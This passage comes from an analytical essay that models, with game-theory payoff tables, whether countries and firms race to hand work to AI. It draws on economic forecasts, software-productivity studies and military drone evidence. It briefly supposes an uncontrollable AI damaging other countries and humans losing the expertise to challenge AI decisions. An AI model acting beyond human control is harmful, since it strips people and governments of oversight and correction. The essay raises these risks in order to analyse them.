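Most of the harm that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes belongs in h, because it falls on the people of the country that delegates. If the French government no longer needs its citizens and stops listening to them, Brazilians have as much influence over their own government as before. The paper describes the eventual loss of human influence as global and permanent, but a harm can happen in every country without being shared in the sense used here. An AI system that nobody can control might cause shared harm, because it could damage foreign power grids or banks too.

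The paper also warns that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may be those whose citizens have the least influence. This is a disadvantage of holding back alone, so it belongs in l.

The following numbers are invented, like those in the labour example. Suppose that delegation brings a country a direct gain of 10, and that a country that delegates alone wins 6 from its rival, which loses the same amount (b = 10, g = l = 6). The game then depends on the harm:

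| Domestic harm (h) | Shared harm from the first country to delegate (s) | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 5 | −6 | Deadlock |
| 12 | 0 | 4 | 0 | −2 | −6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 12 | 6 | −2 | 0 | −8 | −12 | Assurance game |

With a domestic harm of 5, each country gains 5 from delegating even before it wins anything from its rival. Both end up at 5 instead of 0, and neither wants a treaty. With a harm of 12, delegating loses a country 2 at home, but a country that delegates alone still comes out ahead because it wins 6 from its rival. Both therefore delegate and end up at −2.

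In the last row, the first country to delegate also causes a shared harm of 6, perhaps by giving an AI system control that the country can't take back. A country that delegates first is now worse off than it would be under mutual restraint, but a country whose rival has already delegated still does better by following. With these numbers, a country should hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too.

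If there is no shared harm, and b, g and l stay the same, delegation is a deadlock when h is below 10, a prisoner's dilemma when h is between 10 and 16, and harmony when h is above 16. The same two countries could therefore face different games for different kinds of work. Having AI translate forms probably does little harm, so both would be glad to do it. Letting AI decide who goes to prison might do so much harm that neither would want to, whatever the other did. The countries have a reason to negotiate only over work that falls between these extremes.

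Deadlock was much harder to reach with labour protections, because removing one mostly moves money from workers to factory owners and foreign buyers. Delegating work to AI can increase what a country produces, because a clerk whose letters an AI system now writes can do something else. Whether this makes b larger than h depends on how much AI really saves and on whether the clerk finds other work.

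### Harm that builds up

The game in the table is an assurance game only if the first country to delegate does all the shared damage. That may be reasonable for a single uncontrolled superintelligence, but it fits most delegation poorly. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, caused by one sudden event, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative case, many smaller disruptions, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and lost jobs, gradually make societies more fragile, until a shock they could once have survived causes a collapse.

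Suppose, then, that each country's delegation adds its own shared harm, which both countries suffer. A country that delegates now brings some additional harm on itself whether or not its rival has already delegated. This reduces T − R and P − S by the same amount. If g and l are equal, the two differences therefore stay equal, and an assurance game can't arise. With b at 10, h at 12 and both g and l at 6, the possibilities are:

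| Shared harm | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 from each country that delegates | 1 | 0 | −8 | −9 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 6 from each country that delegates | −2 | 0 | −14 | −12 | Harmony |
| 6, but only if both delegate | 4 | 0 | −8 | −6 | Chicken |

In the first row, mutual delegation gives each country −8, as it did in the assurance game. But because each country causes only half of the shared harm, a country still gains by delegating when the other does not, so trust is no longer enough to sustain restraint.

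The last row comes closest to Kasirzadeh's description. There, the world can withstand one country delegating but not both, so each country wants to delegate first and leave its rival to hold back. Real countries wouldn't know where the breaking point was, and both might delegate because they believed it was still far off.

With more countries, each has less reason to hold back from delegating. Suppose that if ten countries all delegate, each loses 6 from the shared harm, and each country causes a tenth of that harm. A country that delegates then adds only 0.6 to its own losses but 5.4 to the combined losses of the other nine.

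### A race among employers

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model this kind of dilution among firms. When a firm replaces its workers with AI, it keeps the whole saving. But the workers it dismisses have less to spend, and every firm in the industry shares the resulting loss of sales. Each firm's best choice is the same whatever its rivals do, even if they hold back.

One of their numerical examples has an industry of seven equal firms. AI does a job for 30 per cent of a worker's wage, so it saves 70 per cent. Dismissed workers recover 30 per cent of their lost income, and workers spend half of their income on the industry's product. Each job lost therefore reduces the industry's sales by 35 per cent of a wage. The firm that cut the job bears a seventh of that loss, or 5 per cent of a wage. Jobs also become steadily harder to hand over, so the extra cost rises from nothing for the first job to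 a full wage for the last.

Each firm goes on replacing workers until the extra cost reaches 65 per cent of a wage (70 − 5), which happens when it has replaced 65 per cent of them. If the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss of sales and stop at 35 per cent (70 − 35). The model's profit formula gives the following payoffs, as changes in a firm's profit in per cent of its original wage bill:

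| Choice | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace nobody or 65% | 21.1 | 0 | 1.6 | −19.5 | Deadlock |
| Replace 35% or 65% | 10.6 | 6.1 | 1.6 | −2.9 | Prisoner's dilemma |

The same seven firms with the same technology are therefore in a deadlock over whether to delegate and in a prisoner's dilemma over how much. They would all reject an agreement to ban AI, but they would all gain from an agreement to replace only 35 per cent of their workers, and each would then be tempted to break it. Delegation can be partial, as some people point out, but firms would still race over how much to delegate.

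Better AI can widen the gap. If an AI system also produces more than the worker it replaces, each firm hopes to use it to take customers from the others. When all of them use it, these gains cancel out, although consumers may get more for their money.

The model leaves out a good deal. Its basic version has owners spending none of their profits on the industry's product. The result would also reverse if dismissed workers found better-paid jobs, because their spending would rise and firms would replace too few workers rather than too many. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that falling profits during mass layoffs would indicate that their mechanism was at work, but they add that layoffs had not yet reached the necessary scale.

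Firms can also be in a prisoner's dilemma without their countries being in one. If all seven firms produce and sell in one country, that country bears the entire loss of sales, and its government can correct the problem alone. In the example, a tax of 30 per cent of a wage on each job done by AI would make every firm stop after handing over 35 per cent of its jobs. A tax on profits or a basic income for everyone would leave the share at 65 per cent, because neither changes what a firm gains by replacing one more worker. Countries are drawn into the competition only if firms can leave or foreign rivals can undercut them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that if only one country taxed automation, it might push automation abroad.

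### When countries care about relative strength

Governments may also want to be stronger than their rivals for its own sake. In the model by Catalini and colleagues, a country's capability is the share of tasks that AI can do more cheaply than people. Its security equals its own capability minus ψ times its rival's capability, where ψ (psi) measures how much the rival's strength worries it. Making AI safer slows its growth, so a country that pauses to improve safety falls behind. They conclude that the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and that both reduce safety to the lowest level they can.

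Their formula supports this conclusion only for some values of ψ. Suppose that racing adds 1 to a country's capability and pausing adds nothing. The payoffs are then T = 1, R = 0, P = 1 − ψ and S = −ψ. T − R and P − S both equal 1 whatever ψ is, so a country that didn't care about its rival at all would race just as readily. What ψ changes is R − P, which equals ψ − 1:

- If ψ is above 1, a rival's gain hurts a country more than an equal gain of its own helps it, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.
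- If ψ is exactly 1, only the balance between them matters. Mutual racing leaves both where they started, and a treaty would gain them nothing.
- If ψ is below 1, both countries prefer mutual racing, and the game is a deadlock.

The formula leaves out the danger of unsafe AI, the main concern of the rest of the paper. If each country that races adds a shared harm of 0.3, the game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever ψ is above 0.4. The case for a treaty therefore depends on how much rivals fear each other and how dangerous the AI is, and more of one can make up for less of the other.

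### What if the AI does the work badly?

If a firm has to pay for its AI's mistakes, delegating to an unreliable system is worth less to it, which should reduce b and slow the race down. Catalini and colleagues compare the cost of having AI do a task with the cost of having a person check the result. Checking is expensive when the consequences take years to appear, as with a corporate strategy or an economic policy. A firm that doesn't have to pay for failures can skip the checking and save that expense too. Suppose a firm gains 10 this way and causes 12 of damage to others. If the law makes it pay for half of the damage, the firm still comes out 4 ahead.

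Checking may also become more expensive as delegation spreads, because experts learn by doing routine work, which AI often takes over first. In the model, the experience available for checking eventually settles in proportion to the time people spend on routine work and simulated practice, and checking costs more as experience falls. If routine work halves and nobody practises on simulations, experience eventually halves too, and checking costs twice as much. Using one AI system to check another is cheaper, but both may miss the same errors.

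This also makes delegation hard to reverse. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes institutions that treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck and remove it, until people no longer have the expertise to challenge the AI's decisions. A government that dismissed its tax inspectors ten years ago would have to train new ones before returning to restraint, perhaps with nobody left to teach them. Its loss from returning would therefore be greater than l alone, and would grow the longer it waited.

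Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, describes a similar trap for individual users. Careful users check AI output, while reckless ones pass it on unchecked. Hila presents this as a prisoner's dilemma, although the payoffs are assumed rather than measured. Once most people delegate without checking, careful users can't keep up and start doing the same, which Hila calls "delegation lock-in". States could push one another to delegate in much the same way. A customs office staffed by people might cope with a neighbour's paperwork until the neighbour's AI systems began to send ten times as much.

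But lock-in may not last. In Hila's model, quality falls once enough people delegate, because errors spread and fewer people can spot them. Hila thinks a minority might keep checking and prevent everyone else from giving up entirely. Catalini and colleagues expect buyers to pay extra for work whose origin they can verify. A country known for careful human checking might then gain from holding back while its rivals delegated, at least in medicine, engineering or insurance. For that work, P − S would be negative. This resembles the suggestion that labour protections can pay for themselves, and needs the same kind of evidence.

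### Who takes the gain and who bears the harm?

Like weaker labour standards, delegation can benefit the people who decide on it at the expense of others in their country. The owners of a company and the head of a government collect most of b, while much of h falls on people who lose their jobs or their political influence.

In the assurance game from the first table, the domestic harm is 12 and the shared harm is 6. If the country's rulers feel only 3 of the 12, their own payoffs are T = 7, R = 0, P = 1 and S = −12. They are then in deadlock and have no reason to negotiate a treaty, although they fear the shared harm as much as everyone else.

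Some rulers may even count part of the harm as a gain. Officials who can refuse illegal orders protect citizens by getting in a dictator's way. Replacing those officials with AI systems removes that obstacle, so the dictator's h may be negative.

In a democracy, voters can make leaders bear more of h by removing them from office, and courts can make companies bear it by holding them liable for damage. Workers in countries with weak labour protections often had neither remedy. But the people who gain from AI are better organised than those it harms. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that AI companies have money and technical expertise, while the workers, consumers and communities that would benefit from a tax are scattered, so companies may get the tax weakened or pass its cost on to smaller firms. They can also threaten to move data centres or reported profits to a country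 with lower taxes.

Irwin and colleagues propose a tax that would be harder to avoid. It would add a percentage to the price of tokens, the units of text in which AI companies charge for their models, in the country where the customer uses them, so moving a data centre abroad wouldn't avoid it. But the tax would apply only to final consumers, so a company that replaced its analysts with AI wouldn't pay it. The tax could raise money for people who lose their jobs, but it would do little to discourage employers from replacing workers.

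Timing matters too, because delegation can weaken citizens' ability to make leaders bear the harm. Strikes are less of a threat to an employer who can use AI instead, as are tax revolts to a government that gets its revenue from AI companies' profits. Redistribution doesn't restore this influence, since people who live on payments from the state depend on it more than it depends on them. With a domestic harm of 12 and no shared harm, rulers who bear all of it are in a prisoner's dilemma and would welcome a treaty. If delegation gradually reduces the part they bear to less than 10, they are in deadlock and no longer want one, although their citizens are no better off. Irwin and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about their tax, and urge governments to pass it while they still have a reason to.

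## How large are the economic gains from handing work to AI?

Countries are in a deadlock over delegation when the direct gain, b, exceeds the harm, but forecasts of b differ by a factor of 300. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares estimates in which AI adds between 0.1 and 30 percentage points to annual growth over a decade. After ten years, a country would be about 1 per cent richer than it would have been without AI at the lowest rate, and more than ten times as rich at the highest.

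### Where the forecasts differ

The lowest forecasts rely on Hulten's theorem. It implies that a small improvement in one activity raises national productivity by roughly the improvement times the activity's share of the economy. If software makes up 3 per cent of an economy and becomes 30 per cent more productive, national productivity rises by about 0.9 per cent.

The economist Daron Acemoglu applied the theorem to AI in 2024. He assumed that AI could affect 19.9 per cent of tasks, but that within ten years it would be worth paying for in only 23 per cent of those, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. On these assumptions, productivity would rise by less than 0.66 per cent over the decade, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026). These figures imply that AI cuts the cost of the tasks where it is used by about 14 per cent, which is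 equal to 25 per cent of the wages if wages are 57 per cent of the cost.

The investment bank Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that AI would raise annual labour productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points. A news report from June 2024, *Goldman sees significant economic upside from AI adoption*, attributes most of the disagreement between Goldman and Acemoglu to two assumptions. Goldman expected AI to automate 25 per cent of tasks eventually, and it counted what displaced workers would produce in other jobs, which Acemoglu did not.

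*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses the same 19.9 per cent share of tasks as Acemoglu, but counts all of it as affected by AI. It extrapolates from experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks to estimate an average productivity gain of 175.1 per cent on affected tasks. Multiplying the two figures by labour's 57 per cent share of costs gives a total productivity gain of about 20 per cent over ten years.

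An estimated gain of 20 per cent is probably too high, because Hulten's theorem holds for small improvements and this one is large. A worker who gets 175 per cent more done finishes each task in 36 per cent of the time it took before. If the economy kept doing its tasks in the same proportions, output would rise by about 8 per cent. It would rise by 20 per cent only if buyers shifted heavily towards whatever AI had made cheaper.

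Other estimates fall in between. *Miracle or Myth?*, a 2024 OECD working paper, gives main estimates of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year, or about 2.5 to 6 per cent over a decade. It combines gains on single tasks with the share of work AI can affect and the likely rate of adoption, so slow adoption can hold down the total even if the technology works well. The AI company Anthropic has modelled a "modest" scenario in which GDP in 2030 is 1.6 per cent higher than without AI, a "substantial" one in which it is 8.3 per cent higher, and an extreme one with a larger gain.

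Explosive growth requires AI to do nearly all work, including research and the manufacture of more chips, so that a country can add workers as fast as it can build machines. The main obstacle is the work people still have to do. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by the economists Jones and Tonetti in which AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas, but tasks are poor substitutes for one another and the slow improvement of human labour holds growth back. Suppose AI did 80 per cent of all work at no cost, while the other 20 per cent took people as long as before. If everyone moved to the remaining work, the country could produce at most five times as much. To produce ten times as much, it would need AI to do 90 per cent of the work.

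### What AI has done for programmers

Software development is a good test of these assumptions because AI has advanced further there than in any other trade. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for colleagues to review.

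Developers at the company submitted about 12 per cent more code changes when they started using AI, and the increase grew as they used it more. The company approached its target in the tenth month. He and colleagues estimate AI's effect at about 50 per cent, using strict controls for other developments over the same period. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the increase, and the company did not have to reverse a larger share of the code changes. But each reviewer had about twice as many to check, and human reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. There was almost no gain in older code. The company gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools, so He and colleagues regard its results as an upper bound for the industry.

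Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked further along the production process. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each AI user with a similar developer from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone changed their output as follows:

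| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. In four large app marketplaces, developers published more new apps from mid-2025, yet total use of new apps in the three months after release did not increase. The new apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them. Demirer and colleagues could not tell which, and their data leave out most software that companies write for their own use.

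Their explanation is that people have become the bottleneck, because somebody still has to decide what to build, review it and release it. More code is a poor substitute for that work, with an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If writing code and reviewing it started out equally important, doubling the supply of code would raise finished output by 21 per cent, and an unlimited supply would raise it by only 26 per cent. Further gains would have to come from automating the review as well, or from dropping it.

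Some of the gain to firms also never reaches the national economy, or reaches it late. Most activities are small parts of an economy, so a gain in one adds little to national output. A worker whose job AI has taken over adds nothing to that output until he finds other work. Firms have to retrain staff and reorganise work before they benefit from AI, so measured productivity can dip before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve.

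### Longer tasks

The cautious forecasts have a weakness too, because they rest on outdated assumptions about AI. Demirer and colleagues note that most published estimates of AI's effect on tasks, typically gains of 15 to 50 per cent, come from studies of autocomplete and chatbots. Newer systems can work alone for much longer.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks this with a measure called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent horizon as the length of task, in hours of expert human work, that the model would complete in half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and now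 reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The trend in METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the test tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

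Real work may also be much harder than the tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation that put the best models' horizon at 26.7 hours, for an 80 per cent success rate, with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The horizon was 133 times shorter in OpenAI's data and 177 times shorter in Google's, or about twelve and nine minutes. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation, which is not METR's own measurement. Still, METR's update also found weaknesses on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful.

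For an employer, AI's reliability matters as much as the length of the jobs it can attempt. Suppose AI attempts a 27-hour job and a person needs four hours to check the result. If AI succeeds half the time and the person redoes the failures from scratch, the job takes 17.5 hours of human work on average, a saving of 35 per cent. If AI succeeds four times in five, the job takes 9.4 hours, a saving of 65 per cent. Acemoglu's implied saving of 25 per cent therefore looks low for work with checkable answers, and so does his estimate that AI will affect 4.6 per cent of tasks. His cautious estimates are easier to defend for work that depends on judgement.

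### How long would a lead last?

A country that builds the best models can't expect to keep them to itself for long. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own chips. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found when a publicly available closed model first matched each leading open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind closed models.

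Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, estimates four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't tune their models to pass. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they didn't release.

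If METR's doubling time applies, a three-month lead lets the leader finish tasks about 1.8 times as long. That could matter a lot in research but may not matter at all for routine office work, where a model that can already do the job doesn't need to handle longer tasks. The follower may also pay less. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found the best open model three points behind the closed leader on one index, at 60 per cent of the price.

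A lead in adoption probably lasts longer, because a country has to gain experience with AI by using it. The company that He and colleagues studied took ten months to double its output, under unusually good conditions. The gain for its AI users increased with accumulated use, but did not clearly increase after any of the three major model releases during that time. Demirer and colleagues did find larger effects from newer generations of tools, so a latecomer with a better model could partly catch up. A ministry that runs on decades-old software would find adoption harder than the programmers in either study did.

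Governments can influence how quickly their economies adopt AI. Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026) describes an OECD report that estimates AI's effect on productivity for each of seven rich economies under slow, medium and fast adoption.

Suppose AI adds 1.5 per cent a year to the output of a country that keeps finding new uses for it, in line with Goldman's old forecast. A country that adopts AI just as widely but uses models three months behind would be about 0.4 per cent poorer. One that refuses to delegate falls behind by a further 1.5 per cent every year. If it starts delegating after five years and takes two more to catch up, its total loss will be about 26 per cent of one year's output.

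Most of that loss is b, the gain the country gave up by not delegating, and little of it necessarily went to its rival. The rival would have gained its 1.5 per cent a year even if both had delegated. Being the only one to delegate brings the rival extra gains only where its companies take customers from the holdout, whose consumers may meanwhile benefit from cheaper imports. Some customers might never come back, particularly in software, where switching suppliers is difficult.

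### Automating a wage bill or removing a protection

Employers can directly compare the savings from automation with those from cutting labour standards. If AI does a job for 30 per cent of a worker's wage, as in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's example, automating a fifth of the wage bill saves 14 per cent of it. Removing a protection that makes up a tenth of labour costs would save as much as automating about a seventh of the wage bill.

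The comparison looks different for a country. Take one with a national income of $100 billion, of which $57 billion is wages, and leave aside any business it wins from abroad. Assume that the protection is worth to workers what it costs their employers, and that people whose time AI frees find work in which they are equally productive:

| Change across the economy | Employers' saving, as a share of wages | Employers' saving | Country's gain |
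|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a protection that makes up 10% of labour costs | 10% | $5.7bn | $0 |
| AI saves 25% of wages on 4.6% of work | 1.2% | $0.7bn | $0.7bn |
| AI saves 64% of wages on 19.9% of work | 12.7% | $7.2bn | $7.2bn |

(The last row comes to slightly less than the 8 per cent above because it ignores the help that freed workers would get from AI in their new jobs.)

With Acemoglu's numbers (second row), employers would gain almost nine times as much by removing the protection as by automating. With the larger AI estimate, they would gain about the same from either. In that case, an employers' lobby might press about as hard for one as for the other, although only AI would make the country richer.

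That gain depends on what work the displaced workers find. If they move to jobs where they produce half as much as before, the country gains $3.6 billion instead of $7.2 billion. If they find no work, the country gains nothing, and automation becomes a transfer from workers to employers, much like removing a labour protection.

The two savings also affect different exports. In the earlier clothing example, where removing a protection cut the cost of a $100 order by $2, labour was only a fifth of the cost. Acemoglu's estimate would take about 23 cents off that order, too little to win many customers, and the larger estimate would take off about $2.50. A software company might spend $70 of every $100 on developers. If the same staff can produce 30 per cent more releases, it saves $16 on each release that used to cost $100, before paying for AI. The company that He and colleagues studied eventually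 spent $856 a month on AI for each developer. If a developer costs $15,000 a month, that reduces the saving to about $13. So a country that sells software could win business from a rival that holds back, while a garment exporter would still have more to gain from cutting protections.

The clothing exporter that took half of one equal rival's orders gained 0.1 per cent of national income. Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on productivity is nearly seven times that gain, and the larger estimate in the table is 72 times it. But a small exporter that took orders from ten neighbours could gain as much as 2.8 per cent of national income, four times Acemoglu's figure for AI, if it could find enough workers. So on the low estimates, delegating to AI does not always bring a larger economic gain than cutting labour protections once could.

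A low b also makes a treaty on delegation more worthwhile. If delegation brings a country 0.7 per cent of national income, harm worth 1 per cent is enough to end the deadlock. If delegation brings 7.2 per cent, the harm has to be worth more than 7 per cent before either country would want an agreement.

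## How do military stakes change the choice?

A country that hands its office work to AI keeps most of the savings even if it has no rivals. The value of armed forces, by contrast, depends on the strength of whoever they may have to fight. If two opposing armies both double their strength, both countries have paid for it and neither is safer. The direct gain (b) therefore matters less in military delegation than in office work, and the two entries for competition (g and l) matter much more.

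### The security dilemma

Countries that want only to be left alone can still frighten one another. Jervis (1978) explains in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that many of the steps a country takes to protect itself make other countries less safe. Britain, for example, needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, so their governments had reason to worry whatever Britain intended.

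Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia did, Russia would gain a considerable offensive advantage. If both did, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money but would be much better off than if Russia alone had built. The memo recommended building. It covered T, S and P but left out R, in which neither country builds and both save their money. Jervis notes that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

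If a country cares only about the balance of strength, every advantage it gains is an equal disadvantage for its rival. This makes g equal to l, so, as in the labour race, an assurance game is impossible without some shared harm. Jervis's comparison of disarmament to a stag hunt can still hold because equal changes in strength need not be equally valuable. A country content with its borders gains little from being able to invade its neighbour, but could lose a great deal if the neighbour could invade it.

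Suppose that defecting costs a country 3 on balance at home, as in the labour example (b = 2, h = 5), but that being the weaker side now costs it 30 instead of 4:

| What both countries want | g | l | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To dominate the other | 30 | 30 | 27 | 0 | −3 | −30 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Only to be safe | 1 | 30 | −2 | 0 | −3 | −30 | Assurance game |

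In the second row, each country should hold back only if it is more than about 93 per cent sure that its rival will too. In the labour example, with l at 4, it needed to be only a little more than one-third sure. High military stakes can make an assurance game almost as hard to escape as a prisoner's dilemma. Jervis makes the same point about Rousseau's hunters, since a man who will starve unless he eats today is likely to chase the hare even if he trusts the others.

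The size of l varies by country. Jervis contrasts Britain after the Napoleonic Wars, an island that could wait to see what an aggressor was doing, with Austria, which had strong neighbours and would have been in grave danger by the time it was sure. Ukraine today resembles Austria. The United States has oceans on two sides and nuclear weapons, so it could fall behind in drones for some years without risking conquest, unless a rival's AI could disable its nuclear deterrent, as *The Manhattan Trap* supposes. At worst, Jervis writes, a country that others exploit loses its sovereignty. By comparison, the clothing exporter that kept its protections while an equal rival dropped them stood to lose about 0.2 per cent of national income.

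Weapons technology also matters. Jervis asks whether offsetting a dollar that the other side spends on attack takes more or less than a dollar of defence, and whether striking first is better than waiting. If defence is cheap and waiting is safe, a country can arm itself without alarming its neighbours much, and l shrinks. Cheap drones could favour either side, since a defender can use them to stop tanks and an attacker can use them to destroy aircraft on the ground. Governments misjudged the balance in 1914, when both sides believed that whoever moved first would gain an insurmountable advantage. Trenches and machine guns then gave the defence the upper hand.

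### What does AI add on the battlefield?

Much of the public evidence comes from Ukraine, where the most common strike drones are now small ones that a pilot steers by video link. Both armies use radio jamming to break this link, but AI guidance lets a drone keep flying without it. According to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, autonomous navigation raises the success rate of strikes from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. It also lowers the cost of a strike, because crews lose fewer drones and repeat fewer missions.

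These ranges look more like estimates from the front than the results of a trial. CSIS concedes that precision is not very high, and that Ukrainian forces may expect a drone to land within a "reasonable radius" rather than at a specific point. The starting figure is also disputable. The Christian Science Monitor cites a Ukrainian official who said in July 2024 that most units hit their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time, though the rate could be as low as 10 per cent for new pilots. AI might therefore double an ordinary unit's success rate rather than quadruple it.

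That difference could decide whether the technology is worth buying. National Security Journal quotes a critic who complains about the cost of the extra chips and cameras and would rather have three standard drones than one with AI on board. Suppose that three standard drones do cost the same as one with AI, and that the AI drone succeeds 70 to 80 per cent of the time in either setting:

| Who is flying | Success rate without AI | Expected hits from three standard drones | Expected hits from one AI drone |
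|---|---|---|---|
| Crews at CSIS's starting rate | 10–20% | 0.3–0.6 | 0.7–0.8 |
| Most units in mid-2024 | 30–50% | 0.9–1.5 | 0.7–0.8 |

On these figures, AI guidance pays for itself when standard drones succeed less than about a quarter of the time. The critic is therefore right about most units, but not about crews that face heavy jamming or have little training.

Progress was also uneven. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, published an assessment titled *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. According to National Security Journal, it found that both armies had struggled to use machine-learning drones effectively in 2024 and early 2025 and had turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. A later article in the newsletter Trench Art reported that AI guidance for the final approach had since spread widely and largely solved the jamming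 problem.

Jamming cannot break the fibre-optic drones' link to their pilots, so a country that insists on keeping a pilot in control until impact has another way to hit its targets. It therefore loses less by holding back alone than the CSIS figures suggest. A lead in military AI may also be short-lived. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that Ukraine started with publicly available AI models and retrained them on its own combat data. Russia could do the same with its own data.

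CSIS's figures measure the benefit of letting AI steer drones, which is a smaller step than letting it choose whom to attack. The Institute for the Study of War describes a Russian drone, the Tyuvik, that strikes autonomously after an operator has picked the target. Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that drones able to strike independently have been used in a few places but are not yet widespread. A government could therefore require people to choose the targets and still keep most of the improvement that CSIS describes.

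In target selection, the promised gain is speed. Emelia Probasco, in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), reported that about 20 people in an American army corps, using AI-assisted software in exercises, did targeting work that had taken about 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps hoped to reach 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which would give each of 20 people 72 seconds per decision if they split the work equally. In an exercise, no enemy feeds the software false information, and matching the earlier staff's pace does not show that the targets were as well chosen.

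Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports officials' assurance that humans make the final decisions. That may be true but mean little if each person has only a minute or so to decide. At the software company that doubled its output with AI, human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment, even without the pressure of combat. The pace also puts pressure on the other side, because an army that takes an hour to check a target may lose that target to an army that takes a minute.

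### What governments are doing

In his January 2026 AI strategy, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of imperfect alignment, meaning AI systems that do not quite do what their users intend. In the terms used here, he judged l to be larger than the harm from unreliable AI. The Chinese government had already written in its 2019 defence white paper that intelligent warfare was on the horizon.

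In September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's scattered drone programmes. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). A memo of 30 November sets a deadline of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress would have to authorise the command, although the memo suggests that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if legislation does not pass. The command's mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which is close to Jervis's question about how many dollars a state must spend to offset each dollar its enemy spends.

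A government might set up such a command in a prisoner's dilemma, in a deadlock, or in an assurance game where it no longer expected others to show restraint. The plan is therefore good evidence only that American leaders do not think they are in a harmony game. It may also change their later payoffs, because a four-star headquarters would have officers and suppliers with an interest in more delegation. Jervis observes that cooperation becomes especially hard when a military-industrial complex values arms for their own sake.

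### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, an American supplier, tried to keep AI out of certain decisions. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using the company's Claude models in 2024. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or use in weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement.

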